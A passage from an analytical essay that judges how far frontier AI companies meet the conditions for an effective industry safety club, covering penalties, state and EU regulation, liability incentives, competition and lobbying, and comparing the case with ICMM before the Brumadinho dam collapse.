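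The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says that Balesni was working with other companies on ways to ensure AI can still be monitored, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more cautious with reviewers, and the three researchers fear this has already happened. At Peach Bottom and Hamaoka, people close to the work knew about the problem before any reviewer did, so a club needs clear rules about what employees may tell its inspectors.

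### Penalties that hurt: not met

A company that misses the Joint Commitment's deadlines faces no announced penalty, and the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan reports. Expulsion wouldn't hurt a company much either, because it could still sell its models.

Antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to create stronger penalties themselves. If competitors agreed to delay their releases, or to stop dealing with a company that broke the rules, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel or a boycott. Nvidia, which sells chips that several other AI companies need, could in theory refuse to supply a careless company, as clothing brands stopped buying from unsafe factories in Bangladesh. But it would lose the sales, and making the decision jointly with the careless company's rivals would risk an antitrust lawsuit.

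Thomas proposes that Congress make membership compulsory and have a government agency oversee the club. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, can discipline more than 3,000 competing firms because it has this kind of legal basis. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a narrower request, for legal certainty that developers may share safety information and methods. That would help a club learn from accidents but would not let it punish anyone.

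### A regulator behind the club: partly met

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. It also gives government bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a critical first step but argues that the state needs better ways to assess models and enough information about serious incidents. As passed, the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size. New York and Illinois have similar laws.

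The EU AI Act is stronger on paper. It lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers only from August 2026, so they have hardly been tested. Thomas also points out that the Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

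The Trump administration negotiates voluntary deadlines through a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Two bills proposed after the Hugging Face incident would go further. One would have the Commerce Department accredit security auditors, and the other, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. Congress had passed neither by early December.

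Government investigators also lack a clear role after an AI accident. Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash.

### Safety that pays the member: partly met

AI companies have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday failures, since customers avoid products that leak data or damage their systems. Preventing a catastrophe is different, because a company can't pay for more harm than it can afford. Thomas argues that AI companies will therefore discount the largest risks. If a catastrophe has a yearly probability $p$ and would cause harm $L$, and the company is worth $W$, its expected loss from liability is at most

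$$p\times\min(L,W)$$

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. Precautions that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would benefit society but not the company.

Insurance is unlikely to close this gap by itself. According to Thomas, private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. Nuclear companies accept INPO's inspections partly to get cover for their own plants. Most victims of an AI accident would probably be people outside the company, so AI companies have less reason to accept inspections in return for insurance.

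Insurers could still discourage the worst practices. Thomas credits cyber insurers with getting customers to adopt basic protections such as prompt software updates, after decades of failure. But it is much less clear what AI insurers should require, because the technology changes quickly and much of the relevant information is secret.

Large customers could give companies a more direct financial reason to invest in safety. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would resemble the pressure that foreign buyers put on Chilean timber companies. For now, however, a company that spends longer on testing risks losing customers and investors to a faster one.

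### Few members that compete little: partly met

This score depends only on the first half of the condition. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, and Thomas expects a compulsory US body to have perhaps a dozen members. Both groups are small enough that each member could easily keep track of the others.

But AI companies compete intensely on the things a safety club would regulate, such as how long they test a model and when they release it. Thomas reports that OpenAI cut its testing time under competitive pressure. Anthropic said it had dropped a safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

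Nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas when they founded INPO, so a plant in Pennsylvania lost no customers by explaining its maintenance methods to an inspector from Ohio. AI companies' methods are valuable secrets. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information that could help other developers advance faster. A frontier AI club would therefore struggle to use competitors' employees as inspectors, which is one of INPO's main methods, and would need its own staff or outside experts.

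### Separation from lobbying: unknown

The companies have not decided how separate their planned Standards Authority will be from their lobbying. It could have its own staff, budget and independent board, or it could depend on the same executives who negotiate with governments.

The companies have strong views on the law that would back a standards body. OpenAI wants Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models, yearly outside audits and enforceable penalties for breaking safety and disclosure rules. But under its proposal, the government's testers could not block a release, and a company could release its model if they missed their deadline. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Some of these proposals are stricter than current federal rules, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as an attempt to avoid oversight. Still, a standards body that had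 to defend the proposals would have trouble criticising gaps in the law.

### The closest existing programme

On these scores, frontier AI most resembles the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) before the Brumadinho disaster:

| Condition | Frontier AI, December 2026 | ICMM before 2019 | Responsible Care, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared damage | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Visible performance | Partly | Partly | Partly |
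| Independent review | Partly | Partly | No |
| Real penalties | No | No | No |
| Regulator behind it | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safety pays | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Few members, little rivalry | Partly | Partly | No |
| Separate from lobbying | Unknown | Partly | No |

"Partly" covers a wide range, so six matching scores are not strong evidence on their own. The shared details are more convincing. ICMM's 2016 rules on dams and the Joint Commitment both require internal and external checks by a deadline, but neither sets a common standard or an independent way to choose auditors. Nobody has measured ICMM's effect in those years, so the similarity does not prove that the AI commitments will fail. But Vale's dam collapsed two months after ICMM's deadline, while it held a valid certificate from an auditor that Vale had hired.

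The best argument against this comparison is that METR has behaved very differently from Vale's auditor. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, yet Anthropic gave it more access that October. In November METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence from its latest assessment. Mining companies before Brumadinho had no comparable critic with access to their internal records. So far this advantage depends largely on one evaluator and one unusually open company. It would be much greater if every member had to accept the same scrutiny and could not end it after a bad report.

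The score for independent review could change soonest, because all six companies are due to appoint auditors by 31 December. A full score would also require somebody other than the companies to choose the auditors. Visibility could also improve quickly if METR repeats its four-company trial, as it tentatively plans to, and publishes results for each company. The Standards Authority's founding rules, possibly due in early 2027, should show how separate it will be from lobbying and whether it can punish members. Rivalry will probably be the slowest to change, since no company can reduce it alone.
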